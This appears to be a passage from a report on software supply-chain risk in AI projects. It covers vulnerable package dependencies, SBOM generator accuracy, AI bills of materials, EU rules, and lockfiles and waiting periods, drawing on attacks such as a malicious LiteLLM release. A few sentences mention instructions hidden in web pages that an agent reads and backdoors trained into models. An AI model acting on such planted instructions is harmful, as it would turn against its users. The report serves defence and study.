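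The delay includes the time before anyone notices the flaw, the time the package's developers take to release a fix, and the time each project takes to install the fixed version. The developers often release the fix before the flaw is disclosed.

### Flaws in 52 language model projects

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the public code of 52 open language models. They found that it imported 482 packages, including 94 that come with Python itself. Snyk's database listed 890 known flaws in these packages. They did not examine the packages' own dependencies.

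Of the 52 projects, 33 had a file listing the package versions they needed. In 25 of these (75.8%), the file allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Users would not necessarily have installed a flawed version, because the researchers counted a version range as vulnerable if any version in it had a flaw. For example, a project that accepted every version of a library from 4.0 up would count even if only 4.0 was flawed and pip would normally install the latest version.

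Exact pins are better evidence than version ranges because the installer must use the version named. Of the exact versions pinned, 19.8% had a known flaw, compared with 28.5% of the ranges. The worst case was the transformers library, where 18 of the 22 version rules included a flaw.

TensorFlow (a library for building models), Django (a framework for building websites) and Ansible (a tool for managing servers) account for 632 of the 890 flaws, or 71%. Django and Ansible have little to do with AI in particular. TensorFlow alone had 200 of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021, the peak year. The study's averages therefore reflect a few large packages more than a typical AI project.

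| Period | Median | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First flawed release to disclosure | 56.2 months | Known flaws in the packages |
| Disclosure to first fixed release | 25 days | The 28% of flaws fixed after disclosure |
| Fixed release to the project's update | 11 days | Projects that made a security update |

Another 68.9% of the flaws already had a fix when they became public, and 3.1% never got one.

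The 11-day figure makes the projects look quicker than they were, because it leaves out those that never updated. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted any change that the researchers recognised as a security fix. These nine had made 100 such changes, 79 of which updated a package, and the slowest update came 502 days after the fixed version came out. The researchers found the changes by searching for words such as "vulnerability" and "attack", so they would have missed fixes by a maintainer who updated everything once a month.

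### Nested libraries in 3,859 applications

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and read the list of libraries that came with each one. They then traced each library's dependencies, layer by layer, until they reached packages with no further dependencies. This added 2,773 nested libraries to the 6,089 library versions in the applications' own lists.

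The most common depth of a library's dependency chain was seven, and the maximum was 15. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) reported an average depth of 1.59 and a maximum of nine. They mapped 13,486 packages from PyPI and npm but kept only those they considered related to language models, which shortens most chains. The larger figures are a better guide to how much outside code an application installs.

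Ma and colleagues found 1,229 known flaws in the libraries. About half of the applications (49%) relied on at least one affected library, and some relied on more than 35. The 49% figure is lower than the 75.8% for model projects, even though it includes nested libraries. This doesn't show that applications are safer, because the two studies used different samples and different rules for version ranges. An application that published no list of libraries could also have been counted as unaffected.

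Fixed versions existed for 1,152 of the 1,229 flaws, or 94%. But the researchers state that nearly 30% of the affected applications had no fixed version to update to. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the 77 flaws without a fix were in very widely used libraries. By either figure, updating would have helped most of the affected applications.

The sample is broad but does not consist of company software. Almost two thirds of the applications had 50 likes or fewer, and many were probably demos their makers had stopped maintaining.

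Most of the packages a flaw affects are in the nested layers. Hu and colleagues traced 180 flaws through their map and counted the packages affected at each layer. The average was 8.3 in the first, 142.1 in the second and 237.8 in the third. A few central packages raise these averages, and the medians were 3, 5 and 31. In their main example, a flaw in transformers affected 16 packages directly and 1,336 in total.

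### What it means for a model to rely on another

Ma and colleagues also report that applications directly named 2,975 of the 109,211 models in the dataset, and that 42.8% of those 2,975 rely on other models. The models that rely on others were further trained versions of earlier ones, and the longest chain had a depth of 40.

A model made by further training another model depends on the original more loosely than a program depends on a library. The training usually produces a new file, which a program can load without the original. If the original was a pickle file with planted code, that code would not automatically be in the new file. However, a hidden behaviour trained into the original might survive, and a later correction to the original would not reach the new model.

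The researchers traced 98,436 of the models (90.1%) back to 161 starting points. This concentration is partly due to how they built the dataset. They began with models used in applications and collected those models' relatives, so a model with thousands of descendants added all of them to the total.

Far fewer links were found between datasets, only 68 among more than 2,400. Publishers seldom record where a dataset came from, so the true number is probably much higher.

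### How many of the flaws could let an attacker in

The most common type of flaw in the study by Liu and colleagues is denial of service, which lets someone crash or overload a program. This can be expensive for the victim, but by itself it does not give the attacker access to the victim's systems. The numbers below come from the study, with some types combined.

| Type of flaw | Number | Could it give entry? |
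|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 262 (29.4%) | No |
| Writing or reading outside the proper memory area | 115 (12.9%) | Sometimes |
| Exposure of information | 50 (5.6%) | Only if it reveals something like a password |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 29 (3.3%) | Sometimes |
| Running the attacker's code | 29 (3.3%) | Yes |
| Four other common types | 141 (15.8%) | Usually not directly |
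| 111 rarer types | 264 (29.7%) | Depends on the type |

At least 29 of the 890 flaws, about 3%, are of a type that lets an attacker in directly. Adding every memory error would raise the total to 144, or 16%. That is probably too high, because an attacker often needs a second flaw to turn a memory error into control of a machine, as in the video attack on vLLM. But the rarer types include some command injection flaws, which can also let an attacker in.

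Maintainers seem to make a similar distinction. Denial-of-service flaws were rare in the security changes that Liu and colleagues examined, but flaws that let an attacker run code remotely were fairly common.

One of the serious flaws was in PyTorch's function for loading saved models. In versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code even when the programmer used a setting that people had believed safe. For a company that loads strangers' models, this single database entry matters more than dozens of ways to crash TensorFlow.

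### Why a flaw is not evidence of an intrusion

A flaw in a dependency can lead to a break-in only if the program uses the flawed code, an attacker gets suitable input to it, and the company's other defences fail. A version number in a list doesn't show whether any of these conditions is met.

Li and colleagues tested the first two conditions on the agent skills they collected from ClawHub. Of the 3,128 skills whose package versions they could determine, 1,555 (about half) depended on a version with a known flaw. They checked these by hand and found that input from the agent could reach the flawed function in only 47 of them (3.0%).

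Much of the difference came from packages that the skills never used. Only about a quarter of the matches between a skill and a flaw involved a package that the skill imported when it ran. Many of the others involved packages that the skill's author had listed but never imported, or had needed only for development.

Only five of the 47 reachable cases involved a type of flaw that the researchers considered relevant to attacks through an agent, such as one that lets an attacker run code or get past a login. Another 15 involved a web request library with a flaw that leaks passwords only if the user keeps them in a particular file.

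The 3% figure covers only attacks in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, so it does not apply to servers such as LiteLLM. Anyone who can connect to a server can send it requests directly, which is how attackers could reach Starlette's flaw. Li and colleagues found a flaw in one skill's server software that a remote user could have triggered, but they did not count it because the attack did not go through the agent.

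Flaws in the skills' own code were much easier to exploit than flaws in their dependencies. In an isolated test environment, the researchers exploited 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code and none of 14 in dependencies. With a live agent, the attacker's input triggered a flaw in the skill's own code in only 10 of 200 skills. Someone reviewing a skill should still probably read its scripts before working through a long list of package warnings.

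### What would link the counts to attacks

Neither of the two large studies from 2025 matched the flaws it found to break-ins. Liu and colleagues state that they measured possible exposure, not confirmed exploitability. To link flaws to break-ins, researchers would need the exact versions running on real systems, and logs or incident reports showing which flaw an attacker used. They could also compare the flaws with CISA's catalogue. A match would show that a flaw is useful to attackers, but not that they had used it against the sampled projects.

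Developers' own reports can provide some of this evidence. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2025) describes how users of Ultralytics, a package for AI models, noticed that the version on PyPI didn't match the public code. Attackers had planted a cryptocurrency miner in it. Developers of other projects that used the package, including the image generation tool ComfyUI, then reported mining on their users' machines, which connected the release to particular victims.

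Researchers who later traced flagged models on Hugging Face used a language model to pick out 312,868 discussions that seemed to concern security in AI projects. They read a sample of 753 and found dependency security problems in 24% of them, most often an outdated package with a known flaw. Fewer than 0.1% of all the discussions included a CVE number. This figure doesn't measure the share of flaws missing from official databases, because many discussions concern the same problem and the researchers also counted crashes and incompatible versions as security issues.

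Counts of known flaws are also a poor measure of the risk from malicious releases. A project with no known flaws could have installed the poisoned LiteLLM on the morning of 24 March 2026. The version rules that a project sets are a better measure of this risk. Of the packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% had rules that allowed a malicious version. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,660 public setups for AI coding agents. Among those that included settings for MCP servers, 24.5% named at least one package without pinning its version. Callum McMahon's laptop was infected through such a setup.

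### How long old components stay

Developers often publish agent skills that already contain publicly known flaws. Li and colleagues found that 78.3% of the affected skills had at least one flaw that was public before the skill came out. The typical such flaw had been public for 676 days, and a fixed version nearly always existed.

Many skill authors had copied a list of every package installed on a computer instead of listing only what the skill needed. Five authors' lists accounted for 85.8% of the flawed versions that Python skills pinned exactly. One author had put the same 127-line list into 40 skills. In these cases, an unpinned installation would often have avoided the flaws.

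Six months later, 88.7% of the flaws that the researchers could recheck were still there. Authors had upgraded or removed the affected package in only 1.7% of cases, although many were still maintaining their work, as 55% of the affected skills had a new version by then.

Models tend to stay in projects too. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed the releases of 323 open-source projects that use downloaded models. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 steps between releases, about a third as often as they changed their libraries. Developers usually added new models without removing the old ones, sometimes just to test a model they already had.

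Part of this difference comes from the counting method. The researchers counted a new version of a library as a change, but they identified models by name, so they would have missed a publisher replacing a model's files under the same name. The finding that models accumulate is more useful here, because each old model is another component that somebody must remember to check.

### Are AI projects worse off than other software?

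Liu and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 study by Alfadel, Costa and Shihab, which covered 1,396 flaws in 698 Python packages of all kinds.

| Measure | Packages used by language model projects | Python packages generally |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from first flawed release to disclosure | 56.2 months | 39 months |
| Flaws fixed only after disclosure | 28% | 41% |
| Flaws of medium severity | 48% | 64% |
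| Flaws of high severity | 30% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that flaws in the AI packages stay hidden longer and tend to be more severe. They suggest that fewer people examine these packages. If so, attackers have more time to find a flaw before defenders do. Few projects have security fixes, which suggests that many research teams stop maintaining a model's code after publishing it.

TensorFlow has many of the flaws, but a single release fixed 117 low-severity ones, which looks more like the result of a thorough search than of neglect. Such a search turns up old mistakes, which lengthens the median time to disclosure even as the software becomes safer. The AI packages also had a smaller share of flaws that became public before a fix was available.

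The severity figures are also inconclusive. High and critical flaws together make up 34.7% of the AI sample. Liu and colleagues give only the medium and high shares for the Python sample, so its combined share of high and critical flaws could be anywhere from 25% to 36%.

A more basic problem is that the comparison is between two sets of packages, not between AI projects and other projects. The AI set includes Django and Ansible, which plenty of non-AI software also uses. There is also no matching figure for the 75.8% or the 49%. To find out whether AI projects are worse off, researchers would need to take AI and non-AI projects of similar age, size and popularity, work out every installed version on the same day, and check them against the same database.

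The best evidence that some AI software is worse off comes from agent skills. Li and colleagues found that 58.5% of flaws in skills' dependencies were already public when they entered, compared with 7% in earlier research on npm projects. They also found that about 70% of the skills using npm had no lockfile, whereas over 90% of mainstream npm projects have one. The npm figures used for comparison come from separate studies, and a few authors who copied very long lists may have raised the figure for skills considerably. But the gaps are large, and a plausible reason is that people publish skills without the automatic checks and update tools that established software projects use.

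The studies show that known flaws are widespread in AI projects as a whole, but they don't show that the problem is worse than in other software. A company's exposure probably depends more on how it chooses and updates its packages than on whether its product uses AI.

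## Tracing dependencies: how it works and what it prevents

A company can update or remove a nested dependency only if it knows the dependency is there. Dependency tracing means finding every outside component in a system and recording what brought it in. The usual result is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. An SBOM helps a company find known flaws and clean up after an attack, but it doesn't stop anyone from installing a malicious release that nobody has reported yet.

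### Collecting the components

The malware on Callum McMahon's laptop in March 2026 came through a short chain:

```
Cursor                         code editor
└── futuresearch-mcp-legacy    MCP server
    └── litellm 1.82.8         malicious release
```

Cursor started the server through the launcher uvx, which downloaded the newest version of LiteLLM. A tracing tool could have checked several places on the laptop, but each would have shown only part of the chain.

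| Where the tool looks | What it would have found | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| McMahon's own project | LiteLLM 1.70.4, a safe version | The MCP server |
| Cursor's settings | The command that starts the server | LiteLLM |
| The server's declared requirements | LiteLLM, with no upper limit on the version | The version that uvx chose |
| uvx's cache of downloaded packages | LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Cursor's part in starting the server |

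Declared requirements list the packages a project needs. A tool can read them quickly because it doesn't have to install anything, but they often give a range of versions. A lockfile gives exact versions, but only for its own project. SBOM tools usually start from a project's folder, as *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues, 2024) describes. On this laptop, a scan of McMahon's project would have correctly reported a safe version of LiteLLM while the malware ran from another folder.

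A tool can also use Python to list the installed packages. Python programs often keep their packages in separate folders called environments, so one laptop can hold several versions of LiteLLM. The list covers only the environment the tool checked. uvx keeps its copies of packages in a cache. McMahon wrote for FutureSearch that he would never have found the package there without Claude Code.

The most thorough method is to examine the files themselves, which can also reveal bundled libraries such as OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg. But the searcher has to know what to look for. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first public warning, told readers to search their caches for the startup file that the attackers had added to version 1.82.8. That search alone would have missed version 1.82.7, which had no such file.

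Timing was a problem too. uvx downloaded the malicious version six minutes after its upload, and nobody reported it to PyPI for another hour. An inventory from the previous night would not have included that version, and one made at 10:59 could have listed it, but with no warning that it was malicious.

### Joining the list into a graph

A list of installed packages shows that LiteLLM is present, but not why it was installed. A tracing tool finds the reason by building a graph in which each point is one version of one package, with arrows to everything it needs. An investigator can follow the arrows from Cursor to LiteLLM, or trace them backwards from LiteLLM to find everything that could have caused it to be installed.

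McMahon needed the backward direction, because deleting the package did not stop Cursor from starting the server that needed it.

The arrows in a dependency graph connect correctly only if every tool uses the same name for the same package, and the names often differ slightly. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) found that the SBOM generator Trivy changed "typing_extensions" to "typing-extensions", while another generator, Syft, kept the underscore. A program comparing the two lists character by character would count two packages. Many tools therefore use a package URL, a standard identifier that combines the registry, name and version, such as "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8".

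### Matching versions and testing reachability

The next step is to compare the list with a vulnerability database. The entry for Starlette's host name flaw covers versions before 1.0.1, so a scanner that finds Starlette 1.0.0 raises an alert. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend Google's OSV-Scanner for this step because its database stores version ranges in a form that software can compare exactly.

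A missing version makes the match much less useful. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) looked up setuptools, a package that helps build other Python packages. The database returned two flaws for version 77.0.3. When no version was given, it returned six, and the user would have to work out which applied.

Even when a scanner correctly matches a component to a known flaw, the program often never uses the flawed code. Zhou and colleagues ran two scanners on accurate component lists for 16 open-source projects, then inspected the source code behind every alert. Only nine of the 113 alerts were real. In one Ruby project, ten alerts came from a large library whose flawed parts the project never loaded.

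The researchers then checked whether each project called the functions described in the warnings. This reduced the alerts from 113 to 42 and kept all nine real ones. False alarms fell from 104 to 33, but they were still most of the remaining alerts. The sample was small, and the method can miss code that a program loads in unusual ways while it is running.

The check is difficult to automate in Python because most warnings describe the flawed function only in prose, if at all. The vulnerability database for the programming language Go lists affected functions in a fixed format. An automatic check by Zhou and colleagues cut the alerts for 12 Go projects from 121 to 31. A supplier that has done such a check can publish the result in a standard format called VEX, but customers must still trust that the supplier checked properly.

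Filtering alerts by reachability is sensible for accidental flaws but dangerous for malicious releases. The planted code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM. A scanner that hid alerts about packages the program never imports would have hidden the alert about this release. A company should treat any installed malicious release as urgent until it knows what triggers the planted code.

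### Searching after an attack

Once somebody reports a bad release, the company can search its dependency graph backwards from that version to list the affected programs and machines. In its notice about the March attack, LiteLLM told people to also check for cases where another package had brought in LiteLLM without pinning its version. Without a graph, someone has to check each laptop, build server and Docker image by hand.

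The search has to cover past installations. If a build server installs a malicious version one day and a clean one the next, its current SBOM will list only the clean version, although the attackers might already have the server's access tokens. The company therefore needs dated SBOMs, or installation logs that go back far enough. It also needs to know which credentials each affected machine could access, which an SBOM normally doesn't record.

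Tools used to build software are easy to leave out of a dependency inventory. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, but LiteLLM does not need Trivy to run, so an ordinary SBOM of LiteLLM would not include it. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend a separate inventory of pipeline tools, which they call an "Action Bill of Materials", linked to the Docker images those tools helped build. This inventory should include the tool that generates the SBOM, since Trivy is one of the most popular SBOM generators.

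### How accurate are the tools?

SBOM generators do poorly on Python, the main language of AI development, unless they have a lockfile to read. Bhuiyan and colleagues took 200 popular Python projects from GitHub, installed each one's dependencies in a fresh environment and recorded every package pip installed, including nested ones. They compared these records with the SBOMs from four generators.

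| Generator | Installed packages it found | Listed packages that were really installed | Correct version, among packages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% |

To match a flaw reliably, a scanner needs both the right package and the right version. Multiplying the first and last columns gives an estimate of how often it would have both. The result is about 46% for Microsoft's tool and 9% to 12% for the others, but these figures are approximate because the columns are averages across projects.

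The low figures in the middle column may be partly due to different definitions of what belongs on the list. A project can have extra requirements for testing or building its documentation, and a generator that includes them would score badly when its list is compared with an ordinary installation. The missing packages are harder to explain this way.

Across the study's Python projects, GitHub's SBOMs had 9,575 entries for PyPI packages without a version. In 62% of these cases, the programmers had named the package in their requirements file without giving a version. To find the missing version, a tool would have to install the packages or work out what pip would choose, and the answer might change the next day.

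Lockfiles solve much of this problem. Zhou and colleagues ran Syft and Trivy on 65 Python lockfiles containing 1,997 package entries, and both tools reproduced every name and version. They treated the lockfile as the correct answer, so the experiment shows that the tools can copy a lockfile accurately, but not that the lockfile matches what is running on a server.

Gym, OpenAI's library for training AI systems by trial and error, listed 15 direct dependencies in its requirements file. Syft and Trivy found only the five with exact versions. After the researchers made a lockfile from the same requirements, both tools found 32 packages, 27 of which were missing from the first SBOM.

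A lockfile cannot always be added to an existing project. The researchers tried to generate one with Poetry, a Python package manager, for each of 220 projects that had none, and succeeded with 42. They attribute the failures to the variety of build methods in Python and suggest that other tools would handle many of these projects. In *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem*, Cofano, Benedetti and Dell'Amico (2024) had already set up Python projects with identical dependencies in different package managers to study how the choice of manager affects the SBOM.

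A lockfile is not always enough for software bill of materials (SBOM) generators to find every JavaScript dependency either. For *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) made fresh lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript projects and measured what share of the listed packages each generator reported. On average, Syft reported 44%, Trivy 33% and cdxgen about 99%. Bhuiyan and colleagues found similar coverage for Syft (40%) and Trivy (27%) on a separate JavaScript sample.

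Prado and colleagues attribute most of the differences to decisions about what an SBOM should contain. For example, the lockfiles included packages that programmers need only during development. Some people would deliberately leave these out, which can be reasonable for a list of what customers receive, but they run on programmers' laptops and build servers, where the attackers of 2026 found many of their credentials. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a careless reader could take to mean that a project had no dependencies.

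All these tests count packages that a package manager installs. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, also tested six programming languages for code that enters in other ways. The five generators they examined were good at finding managed packages but missed almost all the code that programs take in while being built or run. Official bodies also disagree on what to count. As the researchers read them, the German cybersecurity agency's definition of a component includes code that a program loads while running, but the EU's does not.

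### PEP 770: component lists inside Python packages

Bundled libraries need a different solution because they don't appear in a list of package names. Pillow, a popular Python image library, contains 16 compiled libraries that common scanners such as Syft and Grype do not detect, according to *PEP 770* (Larson, 2025), a formal proposal to change Python's packaging rules. The proposal, accepted in April 2025, lets publishers put an SBOM inside the package.

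Every ready-built Python package has a folder with information such as its name and version. PEP 770 reserves a subfolder called "sboms" for component lists. The program that builds the package can write a list there, and installers must copy it to the user's machine along with the code. A scanner can then use the list to identify the libraries in the package. Larson tested this with a modified version of auditwheel, a tool that copies compiled libraries into Python packages for Linux. Syft and Grype used the lists as intended.

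The standard version of auditwheel has since adopted the proposal. More than 300 projects on PyPI had included such lists by the time of Larson's follow-up, *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* That is a tiny share of the packages on PyPI, but most packages bundle nothing and don't need a list. Other build tools can add lists too. Maturin does so for Rust code and for compiled libraries taken from a Linux system, as described in its *SBOM (Software Bill of Materials)*.

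Publishers don't have to list the code bundled in a package, so a missing list doesn't prove that the package contains none. Bundled Python code is particularly hard to find because it has no standard marker. Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security, searched the 5,000 most popular packages for traces of one common bundling tool. Only 11 used it, but they include pip, Python's standard package installer, and together are installed more than 50 billion times a month.

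Build tools can usually generate a library's entry in a software bill of materials (SBOM) automatically if the library came from a packaging system, such as a Linux distribution's. OpenCV's publishers compile FFmpeg themselves, so somebody might have to write its entry by hand. In early 2026, an entry based on their build instructions could have given the wrong FFmpeg version. Larson warns that a wrong SBOM leads to wrong results in every scanner that uses it, and also recommends recording what the publisher doesn't know.

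### Bills of materials for AI models

An AI bill of materials extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to cover models, datasets and their origins. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, support this. CycloneDX can list a model as a component and attach a model card, which describes the model's purpose, training and limitations. SPDX 3 has separate fields for AI models and datasets, and can record which dataset a model was trained on.

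If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, a company could use this information to search for products that use the model or another model trained from it, just as it would search for a malicious package. The search would work only if every publisher in the chain had recorded where their model came from.

Public models rarely come with enough information for a complete AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a generator from OWASP, a software security foundation, to make one in CycloneDX format for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator also scored each file for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100.

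| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to the source repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every file had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. A check for empty fields would have missed the placeholders.

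The generator probably caused some of the gaps. The field for a model's intended use was empty in all 97,940 files, although many Hugging Face pages have a section on it. Some other empty fields, such as the one for a system's degree of autonomy, belong to SPDX's list for AI models, while the generator writes CycloneDX files. The researchers made these bills of materials themselves from public pages, so the results don't show how complete a list would be if it came from the company that trained the model.

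The score is also a weak guide to the risk of a break-in, because it covers items such as licences and links to research papers, which have little to do with how attackers get in. None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues counted records whether loading the model can run code. A company trying to keep out malicious models would learn more from the file format, the exact commit hash and the trust_remote_code setting.

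### What the rules require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs compulsory for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software. Annex I, Part II, point 1 of the act requires an SBOM in a common machine-readable format that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The act doesn't prescribe a particular format.

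From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must keep the SBOM up to date and give it to the authorities on request, according to SafeDep's *SBOM and the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*. Breaches of the act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

A minimum SBOM lists only top-level dependencies, which are a small part of a typical AI application. For an assistant built on an agent framework, it could leave out LiteLLM, FastAPI and Starlette, which sit beneath the framework. The company would then have no record of Starlette, even though attackers have exploited a flaw in it.

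Since 11 September 2026, the act has also required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws and serious incidents within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This duty began 15 months ahead of the SBOM duty, even though a manufacturer may need a full list of nested dependencies to realise that an exploited flaw affects its product.

On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the act. It is not binding, but the authorities that enforce the act will probably follow it. A change to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 2 August aligns its cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

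ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed organisations at the end of 2025. Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries* reports that 78% said they had begun to introduce SBOMs, though 44% were still running a pilot or a limited deployment, and 79% expected to be ready by December 2027. The survey did not measure whether the SBOMs were accurate. Prado and colleagues warn that a company could break the rules without noticing, simply because of the SBOM generator it chose.

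The United States acted earlier, introducing SBOMs into federal software purchasing through a May 2021 executive order. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, set seven minimum fields, including the supplier, the version and the dependency relationships. None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined fully met this minimum, because they did not name the suppliers.

CISA and its German counterpart sort SBOMs into six types by when they are made, from the design stage to when the program is running. For McMahon's laptop, a list made from source code would have differed completely from one made while Cursor was running. A customer who asks a supplier for an SBOM should therefore ask which type it is.

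### What keeps a malicious release out

Tracing dependencies can prevent attacks through known flaws, as long as somebody installs the fix. Blocking a new malicious release requires controls on what installers are allowed to download.

A build that used a lockfile from before 24 March would have kept its older version of LiteLLM throughout the attack, provided the installer followed the lockfile without updating it. In JavaScript, "npm ci" does this, while the more familiar "npm install" can change the lockfile. The lockfile's checksums only catch files that somebody swaps after the lockfile is created.

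Every project eventually has to update its lockfile, and a waiting period for new package versions protects it when it does. OpenAI began introducing a minimum package age after the axios attack. uv has the "exclude-newer" option for setting a waiting period, and recent versions of pip have "uploaded-prior-to". Vanderlee and Carrera advise JavaScript programmers to wait at least 24 hours, and warn that some older installers silently ignore the setting.

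A waiting period for new releases would have suited McMahon's case particularly well because it applies to every package the installer chooses, including nested ones. Pinning the MCP server in Cursor's settings would not have pinned LiteLLM, so the installer could still have chosen any recent version of it. The waiting period would also have had to cover uvx, because a rule in McMahon's own project would not have affected a server that Cursor started separately.

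Companies can also enforce the wait centrally by blocking direct downloads from PyPI and setting up a private mirror, a server that passes on only approved packages. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends a mirror with a list of permitted versions, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests a seven-day delay. The mirror's logs can later show which machines downloaded a bad version.

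### Would a seven-day wait have worked?

A wait blocks a malicious release if it is longer than the time between the upload and the removal. The PyPI versions of LiteLLM were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes in March and for 1 hour and 44 minutes in October. A seven-day wait would easily have blocked both, and a one-day or even a three-hour wait would also have been enough.

A waiting period in pip or uv would not have blocked the malicious Docker images in October. They were available for at most 2 hours and 34 minutes, so the company could have avoided them by applying a similar delay to images, for example through a mirror. Pinning images by their fingerprints would also have kept them out.

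A long wait before updating leaves systems exposed when the new version contains an urgent fix. In April 2026, LiteLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in the gateway's own code that let an outsider read and change its database without logging in. The flaw affected LiteLLM's default setup. According to SC Media, attackers were using it within 36 hours and immediately targeted the stored keys to AI providers.

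The table compares several waiting periods, assuming that the fix came out at disclosure, that the company installed it as soon as its wait ended, and that attacks began 36 hours after disclosure.

| Wait | Blocks both malicious PyPI releases? | Time without the fix after attacks began |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | None |
| 1 day | Yes | None |
| 3 days | Yes | 1.5 days |
| 7 days | Yes | 5.5 days |

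One day was the best wait for these three events, because it would have blocked both malicious releases and still let in the fix 12 hours before the attacks began, though three events are too few to settle the matter. Santos-Grueiro's larger sample somewhat supports a longer wait, since seven days would have blocked a few more malicious versions than one day. But attacks on new flaws may come faster than they did in April. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig told SC Media that attackers took 23 days on average to exploit a flaw in 2025 and now take hours.

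It is better to delay updates by default but exempt security fixes, as GitHub's Dependabot does. An exemption should require a published warning about the old version, not just the new version's description, because attackers could easily describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Somebody should still look at the new version before installing it.

Exceptions depend on accurate tracing, because a company can make one only if it knows that it has the flawed version. Without tracing, it may delay a fix for a nested package the full seven days because nobody realised it was urgent. Sometimes a company can protect itself without the new version. In April, LiteLLM's developers told users who couldn't upgrade at once to change one setting, which kept attackers from reaching the flaw.

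Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the malicious release in time. In March, McMahon, one of the victims, made the first report to PyPI. If everyone had been waiting seven days, he would not have installed the release that morning. Without another way of detecting it, it might have spread a week later instead.

The October attack suggests this risk is smaller than it looks. A security company's researcher reported the release within half an hour. Security companies inspect new packages as they appear and have no reason to wait. They will miss some attacks, especially if the harmful part arrives later from the attacker's server. A seven-day wait would also have let through the malicious Paperclip skills, which stayed up for 22 days.
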